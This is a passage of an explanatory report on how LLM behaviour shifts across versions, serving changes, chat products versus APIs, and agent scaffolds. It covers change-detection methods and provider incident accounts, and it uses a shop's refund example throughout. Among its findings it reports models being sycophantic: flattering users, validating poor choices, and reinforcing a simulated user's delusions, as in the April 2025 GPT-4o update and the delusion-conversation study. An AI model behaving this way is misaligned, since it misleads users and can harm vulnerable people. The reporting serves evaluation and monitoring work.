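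The low p-value ruled out a lucky set of problems but not an unusual run, because the test treats each model's answers as fixed and only the choice of problems as random. Opus 4.8 had only one run in the first collection, so nobody could estimate how much its score varied between runs.

Ordinary sampling is unlikely to explain the drop to 12 rejections. Opus 5 averaged 26 over its first three runs. If every problem had a fixed chance of rejection and the calls were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of at most about 1.9, so 12 is more than seven standard deviations below 26. Something probably affected many calls in that run at once. The prompts and the reported model ID were the same throughout, and Yang and Wang can't tell whether the served model changed or whether it varies more from run to run than the first three runs showed. Variation that large would also need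 a shared cause, perhaps in the service.

Opus 5 did not decline in general. It still solved 28 of the 30 solvable problems, compared with 29 before. In the same period, the researchers tried an answer form that offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. With this form, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. The new form may have prompted some checking, but the model could clearly still find the flaws.

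Opus 5 may still be the better version. Its lowest count is 12 and Opus 4.8's highest is 9. If the versions were equally good, all four runs of one would beat both runs of the other about one time in 15. It is unclear how much better Opus 5 is, because the difference was 16 problems on one day and three on the next.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

If a change is undocumented, the shop doesn't know when it takes effect, so it has to keep testing. Frequent tests produce false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate averages 1.2 false alarms a day on a service that never changes.

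Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system called Stability Monitor for this problem, and a website, Stability Arena, that publishes its results. The monitor sees only what an ordinary API customer sees. It works in five steps:

1. It uses a fixed set of prompts, the same for every model and every date.
2. It sends each prompt many times, 800 requests in all, and collects replies a few tokens long. It converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers in which similar texts get similar values. These vectors together form a fingerprint.
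3. It computes the energy distance between a new fingerprint and a baseline for each prompt, and adds up the results.
4. It runs a permutation test to find out whether chance could explain a distance this large.
5. It accumulates the evidence from successive fingerprints and declares a change when the total passes a threshold. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline.

The energy distance compares differences between the two fingerprints with differences inside each of them:

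E = 2 · mean|X − Y| − mean|X − X′| − mean|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are two replies from the baseline, Y and Y′ are two from the new fingerprint, and |X − Y| is the distance between their vectors. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel on average. For a yes/no decision, let approval be 1 and denial 0, with approval probabilities *p*₁ in the baseline and *p*₂ in the new fingerprint. The formula then reduces to 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂)², which is twice the loss of agreement caused by a rewording. The distance is therefore 0 for a model that approves half the time on both dates, however often its individual decisions differ.

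The permutation test pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the distance between the groups is at least as large as the observed distance. Suppose the shop got nine approvals in ten sessions in January and six in ten in June. A random split of the 20 decisions gives a difference at least that large 30% of the time. With 90 and 60 approvals in 100 sessions each, a random split would almost never give a difference as large as the observed one.

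For the last step, Leshin and colleagues use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. One way to calculate it from a p-value is 1 / (2√*p*), which gives 5 for *p* = 0.01 and 0.5 for *p* = 1. The monitor could then multiply the e-values together as new fingerprints arrive. If each e-value averages at most 1 regardless of the earlier ones, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 on an unchanged service is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would give a product of 25 and set off the alarm.

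That guarantee is doubtful when every fingerprint is compared with the same baseline. If the baseline happens to be unusual, the later p-values will tend to be low together. The paper doesn't state the monitor's rule for combining evidence or its threshold.

### How often the detectors are wrong

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on models they hosted themselves. They took fingerprints every hour and, after the first few, made one change without altering the monitor.

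| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Compression | Weights with 16 bits each to 8 bits | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The last change took most of a day to detect because its effect is small. If the model approves a refund with 90% probability at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the probability of approval from about 96% to 97.5%.

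The monitor raised exactly one alarm for each change. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate, and the few hours without changes before each one are too few to estimate a rate for months of monitoring, so the results from live services are hard to interpret. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the open model Kimi K2 at one hosting company triggered an alarm. The company may have kept changing its service, or the monitor may be too sensitive to a service that spreads requests over varied machines. The hosting company Parasail confirmed one alarm the following month, telling the researchers that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

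In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured errors more systematically. They made 58 variants of each of five small open models by training the model further, adding noise or deleting weights. They compared three detectors by AUC, which here is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

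| Detector | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities for one output token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The cheapest method sends the single letter "x" and reads the log probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. It did better than the algebra questions only by an amount within the margin of error, but it costs over 2,000 times less. The averages include some very small changes, so all three methods should do better on large ones.

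The researchers also tracked 189 live endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. At those rates, the shop should expect roughly 0.4 to 1.1 detectable changes between January and June.

A second detector uses near-ties between tokens. If one token scores *g* higher than another, and no other token comes close, its probability at temperature *T* is 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*/*T*)). If an update raises *g* from 0 to 0.02, this probability rises from 0.50 to only 0.505 at a temperature of 1, but to 0.88 at 0.01. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore send random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. A later change in the answers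 to these inputs is a sign that the model or its service has changed.

Neither of these cheap methods works on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return log probabilities or allow a low temperature. For such models, a customer has to sample many replies, as Stability Monitor does.

A detected change may not matter to the shop. For example, log probability tracking can detect a single step of further training, which may not change any refund decisions. None of the three methods can distinguish a change in the weights from a change in the service.

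### Five days in April 2025

Providers' accounts of past incidents help show which changes a customer could have caught. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

| Date in April 2025 | What GPT-4o in ChatGPT was |
|---|---|
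| Up to the 23rd | The old version |
| 24th and 25th | Old or new, as the rollout proceeded |
| 26th and most of the 27th | The new version |
| Late on the 27th | The new version with an altered system prompt |
| From the 28th, for about a day | New or old, as the rollback proceeded |
| Afterwards | The old version |

Both the weights and the service changed within five days, while the name stayed the same. A tester who compared 20 April with 30 April would have found no change in the service. Tests at long intervals miss changes that the provider reverses between tests.

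OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

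### Faults under an unchanged name

In the second case, the cause was the service alone. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. It began on 5 August 2025 with 0.8% of requests, and after a routine change in load balancing it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
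- A wrong setting sometimes gave high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply.
- A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the draw. It depended on the batch size and on which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

A pinned snapshot wouldn't have protected anyone from these faults. The first would have been hard for a monitor to detect when it began. Of 800 independent requests in early August, only about six would have gone to the wrong servers. If those servers had denied every refund, an approval rate of 90% would have fallen to 89.3%. In the worst hour, it would have fallen to about 76% under the same assumption.

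Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. A customer who repeated her question in the same chat would probably have got both answers from the same server, so agreement between them would not have shown whether her messages were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message.

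Anthropic found the faults late partly because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, when three separate changes made Claude Code worse for some users, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times, and it reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to keep its text short. In a later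 test, this instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

The API wasn't affected, so a monitor that tested the models there would have found nothing. Tests in new Claude Code sessions would also have missed the second fault, because it appeared only in old sessions. Users' own records were more useful. InfoQ (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. The symptoms she reported largely match Anthropic's account, although Anthropic hasn't confirmed all of her claims.

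Brief faults can also distort a first test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed an image-encoding fault that had made them worse at interpreting images. It recommended that customers who send images run their evaluations again. A shop that first tested the models on photographs of worn shoes during those three days would have taken its baseline from a faulty service.

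### When the change is an improvement

OpenAI's fix improved the models but also made earlier test results obsolete. Temporal stability is about how much behaviour changes, whether for better or worse. A shop that has fitted its prompts and refund budget to the old behaviour has to test again even after a good update.

Not every change should count as a defect, however. If it did, a provider that left a routing error in place would score better on stability than one that repaired it. The provider's intentions don't determine whether a change is a defect either. OpenAI meant its April 2025 update as an improvement, and Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort on purpose.

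For requests with a correct answer, the shop can count how many decisions an update corrects and how many it breaks. Suppose the model decides 80 of 100 clear-cut requests correctly before an update and 88 after it. The update may have corrected eight decisions and broken none, or corrected 20 and broken 12. Accuracy rises by the same amount either way, but in the second case, 12 customers who would have got the right answer before the update now get the wrong one. Some decisions would change between fresh sessions even without an update, so the shop also needs the same two counts from two sets of sessions on the old version for comparison.

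The day-34 refund request has no correct answer, so neither count applies to it. If the approval rate for such requests rises from 60% to 80%, the shop has to decide whether it wants a model that approves more of them, which it can do only if it notices the change.

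## The same model in a chat product and through the API

Suppose the shop tested its model through the API, but its clerks now enter customers' messages in the provider's chat product and select the same model name. The model receives the day-34 refund request with different text around it and under settings the clerks can't see. The same name may also refer to different weights.

### What the product adds

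Through the API, the developer writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and sets most of the options, while in a chat product the provider does this. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from message to reply into nine layers.

| Layer | What a chat product may do | What the clerk can see or set |
|---|---|---|
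| Input | Convert the message before it reaches the model | She sees her own text only |
| Account and routing | Pick a server or model variant by plan, account or experiment | She sees the plan and can only guess at the rest |
| Personal context | Add memory, custom instructions or earlier chats | She can switch most of it off |
| System prompt | Put the provider's instructions first | She can guess from copies that circulate publicly |
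| Model settings | Fix the temperature and reasoning effort | She can choose between a few modes, such as "fast" and "thinking" |
| Serving | Batch requests and spread them over machines | She can only guess |
| Weights | Run some snapshot under the name in the menu | She sees the name |
| Tools | Search the web or run code | She can switch them off in some products |
| Output | Filter or reformat the reply, or add citations | She sees the final text |

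Even the simplest layer can interfere with a test. One product Wang and colleagues tested turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so their software had to enter prompts without pasting. Gemini's product had no switch for web search, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the product and the API, with a request not to search the web.

### The identity problem

Cross-interface consistency compares wrappers while the snapshot stays fixed, but an outsider can rarely verify that two interfaces serve the same snapshot. Let *p*(*w*, *s*) be the approval rate with wrapper *w* and snapshot *s*. If the API serves snapshot *s* and the chat product serves *s*′, the difference that the shop observes is

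*p*(chat, *s*′) − *p*(API, *s*) = [*p*(chat, *s*) − *p*(API, *s*)] + [*p*(chat, *s*′) − *p*(chat, *s*)]

The first bracket is the effect of the wrapper and the second is the effect of different weights. The shop can measure only their sum. Even a sum of zero doesn't prove both are zero, because they may cancel out.

Providers' documentation helps a little in establishing whether a chat product and an API run the same model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, cite OpenAI's statement that the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to the GPT-5 snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses. They point out that two versions of one base model can still differ in later training or in how far the provider has compressed the weights. ChatGPT could also move sensitive conversations to another model, and they found no indication that the API did the same.

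The models behind the chat product and the API can also stop matching without the tester changing anything. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. This happened between two rounds of data collection for *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), and Klem and Peters then had to make their software select GPT-5.3 explicitly.

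The provider could settle the question by running one known snapshot through both interfaces. Change detectors such as Stability Monitor can't distinguish the two causes here either.

### Seven systems on nine benchmarks

In the broadest comparison, Wang and colleagues sent the same prompts to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat product and the API between March and May 2026. They used 858 questions from six benchmarks covering school science, arithmetic, general knowledge and common sense, plus 200 questions each on social stereotypes (from BBQ) and expert knowledge (from AA-Omniscience).

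The ninth, AITA, used 100 pairs of posts based on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One post in each pair came from someone the forum had cleared, and the other told the same story from the opposing side. Clearing both posters counts as sycophantic, and a model's score is the share of pairs in which it doesn't do this.

Each prompt ran five times on each route. Every run used a fresh browser profile, with memory and personalisation off, and every prompt had a new chat. The software waited until the sessions for all models and both routes were ready, then sent the question to all of them within seconds. (An appendix contradicts part of this description and has all 200 BBQ questions sharing one conversation. When the researchers gave each question its own conversation, the scores of the two models they checked moved by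 less than a point.)

| System | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, chat | Repeat agreement, API | Repeat agreement, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 86.0% | 83.9% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 89.7% | 84.7% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.8% | 77.3% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% | 84.7% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | 87.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
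| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 91.0% | 86.6% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 91.4% | 89.4% | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The accuracy columns are plain averages over the nine benchmarks. On average the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the API scored higher in 52 and the chat product in seven. AITA contributes most to the overall gap, with an average gap of 11.9 points. Without it the overall gap is 2.3 points, so a good part of the "accuracy" gap is a difference in sycophancy.

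Repeat agreement measures how often two runs match on whether the answer was right, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. It averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat products. Most of that difference came from the two ChatGPT systems, which scored 3.9 and 5.6 points lower in chat. The other five systems scored about one point lower each.

Rankings changed more. Within a single benchmark, the rank correlation between the seven systems' API scores and their chat scores averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 for AA-Omniscience, where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, but only 0.07 for the arithmetic benchmark, where they ranged from 97.9% to 99.1%. That narrower range amounts to about three questions, so two sets of runs through the same API could easily produce different orders too. This is a reason to distrust close rankings on one benchmark. The order by average accuracy in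 the table above hardly changes between the API and the chat products, with a rank correlation above 0.9.

### Steady on both routes, but different

Claude Haiku 4.5 cleared both posters in 27% of the AITA pairs through the API and 56% in the chat product. Two API runs agreed on 96% of pairs, and two chat runs agreed on 91%. Because the rates differ by 28 points, an API run and a chat run can agree on at most 72% of pairs on average. Someone who measured fresh-start consistency on only one route would find the model consistent and miss the difference between the two.

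GPT 5.4 Thinking was less steady in ChatGPT than through the API. On WinoGrande, a test in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options, its accuracy was 94% through the API but 75% in ChatGPT, and repeat agreement fell from 96% to 78%. The difference in accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. ChatGPT may have reasoned less in some runs than in others, which could explain part of the drop but probably not all of it, since GPT 5.4 still scored 85% through the API with reasoning turned off.

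### As large as a version change?

Wang and colleagues claim that switching from the API to the chat interface can lower a model's score as much as going back a full model version. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points higher through the API than in the chat product. They compare this with the average difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, both through the API.

The 5.0 is a signed average, in which gains and losses can cancel, while the 4.5 is an average of absolute differences. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the two methods give the same result because the API scored higher on all nine benchmarks. But the signed average for the version change is −1.3, because the newer version scored lower on eight benchmarks and 14.4 points higher on AITA. Going back a version would therefore have raised average accuracy slightly.

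In absolute terms, a change of interface moves individual scores nearly as much as this one change of version did, although the evidence doesn't support the comparison with a downgrade. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the interface gap is larger than the version difference on four of the nine benchmarks. WinoGrande accounts for a large part of the interface gap. Without that benchmark, the averages are 3.3 points for the interface and 4.0 for the version. Across all seven systems, the interface gap averages 3.8 points in absolute terms.

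### Imitating the product through the API

If the gap came from settings that API users control, a tester could copy those settings and use only the API. Wang and colleagues tried this with five systems by adding publicly circulated system prompts, which may be incomplete or out of date, to the API requests. Repeat agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat products' 94.8%, and the remaining difference was within the margin of error. The system prompt may therefore explain much of the extra variation between chats.

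It did not reproduce the products' accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that the average absolute gap barely moved, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Their 45 published comparisons give 3.8 and 4.2 instead, which supports the same conclusion. In signed terms, however, the gap in those comparisons shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.5. The prompts lowered API scores by about the right amount overall, but often on the wrong benchmarks:

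| System and benchmark | API | API with system prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88% | 63% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 86% | 56% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79% | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97% | 92% | 92% |

In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a scene. A tester who looked only at the average would think the imitation had worked.

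Other settings had little effect. Changing the temperature, or sampling only from the most probable tokens, changed scores by at most 1.6 points. One of eight tests of reasoning effort showed a reliable change, of 2.2 points. But these tests covered only BBQ and HellaSwag, and the largest gaps were on AITA and WinoGrande. The reasoning tests also compared different amounts of reasoning, not reasoning with none. Turning reasoning off made a larger difference for GPT 5.4, which scored about 86% on HellaSwag without reasoning and 93% with it. A product that automatically turns reasoning on or off could produce a gap that no fixed API setting would close.

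### Sycophancy in four products

Klem and Peters looked at sycophancy in more detail, using 1,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered every post once through the API and three times in new chats. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply validated the poster's feelings or behaviour, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's framing. The test of moral sycophancy needed no judge because the models gave only verdicts, on 1,000 pairs of posts like those in AITA.

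| Model | Validation, API → chat | Soft criticism, API → chat | Accepted framing, API → chat | Cleared both sides, API → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96% → 96% | 75% → 92% | 63% → 93% | 20% → 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% → 93% | 33% → 64% | 45% → 60% | 22% → 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% → 89% | 39% → 61% | 63% → 59% | 11% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% → 90% | 40% → 46% | 62% → 63% | 82% → 43% |

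Most forms of sycophancy were more common in the chat products, sometimes by 30 points. The clear exception was DeepSeek, which cleared both sides about half as often in its chat product as through the API. Repeating the API runs at temperature 0 didn't change the statistical conclusions, though ChatGPT-5.3 didn't allow that setting. The rates varied by less than three points across the three sets of chats, although the judge's label for a post was the same all three times in only 76% of cases.

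The first three columns depend on a judge whose ratings agreed only weakly with people's. Two people rated 100 of the replies, and the judge's kappa with each of them was between 0.19 and 0.34. The judge marked accepted framing in 53% of these replies, while the two people marked it in 31% and 36%. If length or tone affects the judge's ratings, and the chat products' replies differ in style, some of the gap could come from the judge.

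The last column avoids this problem, but a lower rate there can mean a harsher model as well as a more principled one, because a model that blamed every poster would never clear both sides. Klem and Peters tentatively link DeepSeek's result to Chinese norms of social harmony. But the same company's API gave the opposite result, so the developer's cultural setting can't explain the difference by itself.

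Three of these models also appear in the study by Wang and colleagues, which measured moral sycophancy in much the same way.

| Cleared both sides | Wang and colleagues, API → chat | Klem and Peters, API → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% → 34% | 22% → 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14% → 33% | 11% → 21% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 32% → 29% | 20% → 45% |

The two studies agree on the direction of the difference for Claude and Gemini. For ChatGPT, one found three points less sycophancy in the chat product than through the API, and the other found 24 points more. That gap is far too large for the smaller sample of 100 pairs to explain. Klem and Peters asked for a verdict without explanation, whereas Wang and colleagues extracted the verdict from the start of each reply. Wang and colleagues also used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which OpenAI may route differently from other plans.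 Both studies called the model by a "latest" name, which can start pointing to a different snapshot, and Klem and Peters date only their chat runs. Nobody can tell from the two papers which of these differences mattered.

### Twenty-turn conversations about delusions

So far each test has used a single message. Kirgis and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in October 2025, half in ChatGPT and half through the API, which they accessed via a reseller. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who might believe, for example, that clocks and lifts responded to his thoughts. Two research assistants marked every reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing the delusion or flattering the user, and for helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and the figures below are the average totals of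 these ratings per reply.

| Behaviour | 4o, API | 4o, chat | 5, API | 5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved considerably better in the chat product than through the API, whereas in the tests on Reddit posts, sycophancy was usually worse in the chat product. The difference in ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour was more than twice the standard error. ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviour was about the same in the chat product and through the API. Its helpful behaviour was less common in the chat product, but with 14 conversations per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

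ChatGPT-5 was safer than 4o both in the chat product and through the API, but its advantage was larger through the API. 4o's harmful score there was about 6.5 times that of ChatGPT-5, compared with 3.3 times in the chat product. Testing only through the API would therefore have overstated how much safer ChatGPT-5 was in the chat product.

The gap for 4o also narrowed as the conversations went on. The API version started with much more delusion reinforcement and escalation than the chat version, but after turn 15 the two showed about the same amount. By then the input contained many earlier messages, which may have influenced the reply more than the wrapper did. A test of one or two turns would have missed this.

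When the benchmark's creator tested the GPT-5 API endpoint in August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as strong as helpful behaviour, and by October the balance had reversed. If Kirgis and colleagues had compared August's API results with October's chats, they would have found a huge difference between the interfaces, but it would have been mostly due to the difference in dates.

### A gap that opened in three months

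In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) ran the same comparison of interfaces on several dates. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim from 0 to 100. The claim starts from real evolutionary biology and draws unsupported conclusions about ethnic groups and migration. All the models rated a statement of accepted biology near 100 and a refuted statement near 0.

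| Model and date | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, February 2026 | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4, February 2026 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, February 2026 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat, February 2026 | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.2, February 2026 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
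| Claude Sonnet 4.5, February 2026 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

In November, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim high credibility both on the web and through the API. In February it still did so through the API, but on the web 13 of 15 answers were a bare 0, and the others were 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, because Grok's reasoning modes gave moderate scores on the web and never 0. A new instruction or filter could also have produced them. Whatever the cause, the change affected only the web version, so even when two interfaces match well, the report has to say when they were tested.

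The smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the API ran at temperature 0 and the web products used their own settings. Gemini 3 Pro answered 15 every time through the API, while its web answers ranged from 15 to 60. If 15 is merely its most probable answer, sampling would raise the web average even with identical weights and instructions. Temperature can't explain Grok's sharp drop, since the Grok web product had averaged 71.7 under its own settings three months earlier.

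An average score also leaves out refusals. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 declined to rate the claim in all 15 web sessions, saying that a number would lend the claim scientific credibility. Through the API, the same version answered 25 in all 20 runs.

### What an API result says about a product

These differences don't all run in the same direction. Accuracy and repeat agreement were higher through the API for all seven systems in the study by Wang and colleagues, so API tests slightly overstate both for the chat products. Sycophancy was usually more common in the chat products, but not in DeepSeek's moral verdicts, and two studies found conflicting results for ChatGPT 5.3. ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions less in the chat product than through the API. Credibility ratings were higher in the chat product in some cases and lower in others.

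An average gap is also a poor correction for an individual score. Subtracting 3.4 points from an API score would give the right chat score on average, but the 63 gaps that Wang and colleagues measured range from −3 to 28 points, with a standard deviation of about 5.

An API result shows how the tested snapshot behaved with the tested settings. It also gives some evidence about the chat product when the difference between systems is large. Systems scored from 14% to 63% on AA-Omniscience through the API, and their order was almost the same in the chat products. ChatGPT-5 also caused less harm than 4o both through the API and in the chat product. If model X approves 90% of refunds through the API and model Y approves 40%, X will probably be more lenient in the chat product too.

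The 90% approval rate itself doesn't carry over to the chat product, and neither does a two-point lead or a promise that two customers with the same story will get the same answer. Before the shop bases a refund budget on clerks using the chat product, it has to measure the approval rate there, in new chats with memory off. If the two rates match, the shop can report that without knowing whether the snapshots match, because its budget depends only on the product's decisions.

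## The same model inside agent scaffolds and through resellers

In a chat product, the provider decides what text surrounds the customer's message. A company that builds its own agent chooses that text, but may still not know what the model receives, because a scaffold can split one request into several calls and have the model write the input for some of them. If the company buys access through a reseller, the reseller also handles every request and can change it before it reaches the model.

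### What each call receives

Suppose the shop turns the day-34 refund request into a multiple-choice item with the policy, the customer's message and the options "(A) approve, (B) deny, (C) refer to a manager". *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared four ways of presenting such an item to a model.

| Arrangement | Calls to the model | What happens to the refund item |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One | The model reads the whole item and answers |
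| ReAct | One, plus another after each use of a tool | The model reads the whole item, writes down a thought, may use a tool, reads the result and continues |
| Multi-agent | Two or three | The model answers the whole item, a critic (the same model with other instructions) reviews the answer, and the model may revise it once |
| Map-reduce | Up to five | The model splits the item into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers |

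ReAct was a light scaffold in this study. Its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and the model used a tool in fewer than a quarter of the runs. The other runs were single calls with extra instructions.

Map-reduce is the only one of the four that breaks up the item:

1. The decomposition call receives the whole item and writes sub-questions, such as "Is day 34 within the refund period?" and "Are the shoes unworn?"
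2. Each worker call receives one sub-question, without the original item.
3. The reduce call receives the workers' answers together with the original item, and picks A, B or C.

The options usually disappear at the second step. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found markers of answer options in 75 of the decomposition inputs (not every item had options). The markers reached none of the first workers, three of 148 second workers and five of 125 third workers. In the refund example, no worker's prompt would include the option of referring the case to a manager, or mention the hospital if neither sub-question did. The reduce call has the full item again, but it also has two answers that don't take the customer's reason into account.

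### A drop of seven points

Gringras gave six models 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks in each arrangement, which left 60,112 scored answers after exclusions. Each benchmark defines a "safe" answer differently:

- BBQ, a test of social bias, requires the answer that the passage supports, or "unknown" if the passage doesn't settle the question.
- TruthfulQA requires the true answer instead of a popular misconception.
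- XSTest and OR-Bench, which count as one benchmark here, require the model to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones.
- The sycophancy items require an answer that doesn't simply match the user's stated views.

Direct prompting scored 75.9% overall, ReAct 75.1%, the multi-agent scaffold 75.0% and map-reduce 68.6%. The loss under map-reduce was 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 8.1. The other two scaffolds stayed within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. (Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models. Without that model, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points.)

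To find out how much of the loss came from the missing options, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models each answered 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items per condition. Out of 1,000 answers in each condition, 854 were safe with direct prompting, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. The change recovered about 60% of the loss overall, ranging from 91% for Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4 Maverick. Some of the recovery may have come from the added instruction.

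Using several calls does not seem harmful in itself. In another comparison, three workers each received the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. On multiple-choice items, this scaffold and direct prompting both scored 772 out of 1,100. A developer who uses map-reduce will see the lower scores, but they don't show that the model has become less careful, because in many of the calls it was answering a different question.

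### Opposite changes behind a small average

The multi-agent scaffold stayed within the 2-point margin overall, but its scores on three of the four benchmarks changed by more than that. On BBQ items where the passage gives the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because the critic's instructions to look for bias made the model answer "unknown" too often. Accuracy rose slightly on the ambiguous items, which make up half of BBQ, so the score for the whole benchmark fell by about 7.6 points, nearly as much as under map-reduce. Gains of 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy offset most of this loss in the overall average.

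Models can also cancel each other out. The table gives each model's change from direct prompting, in percentage points.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
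| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No valid data |

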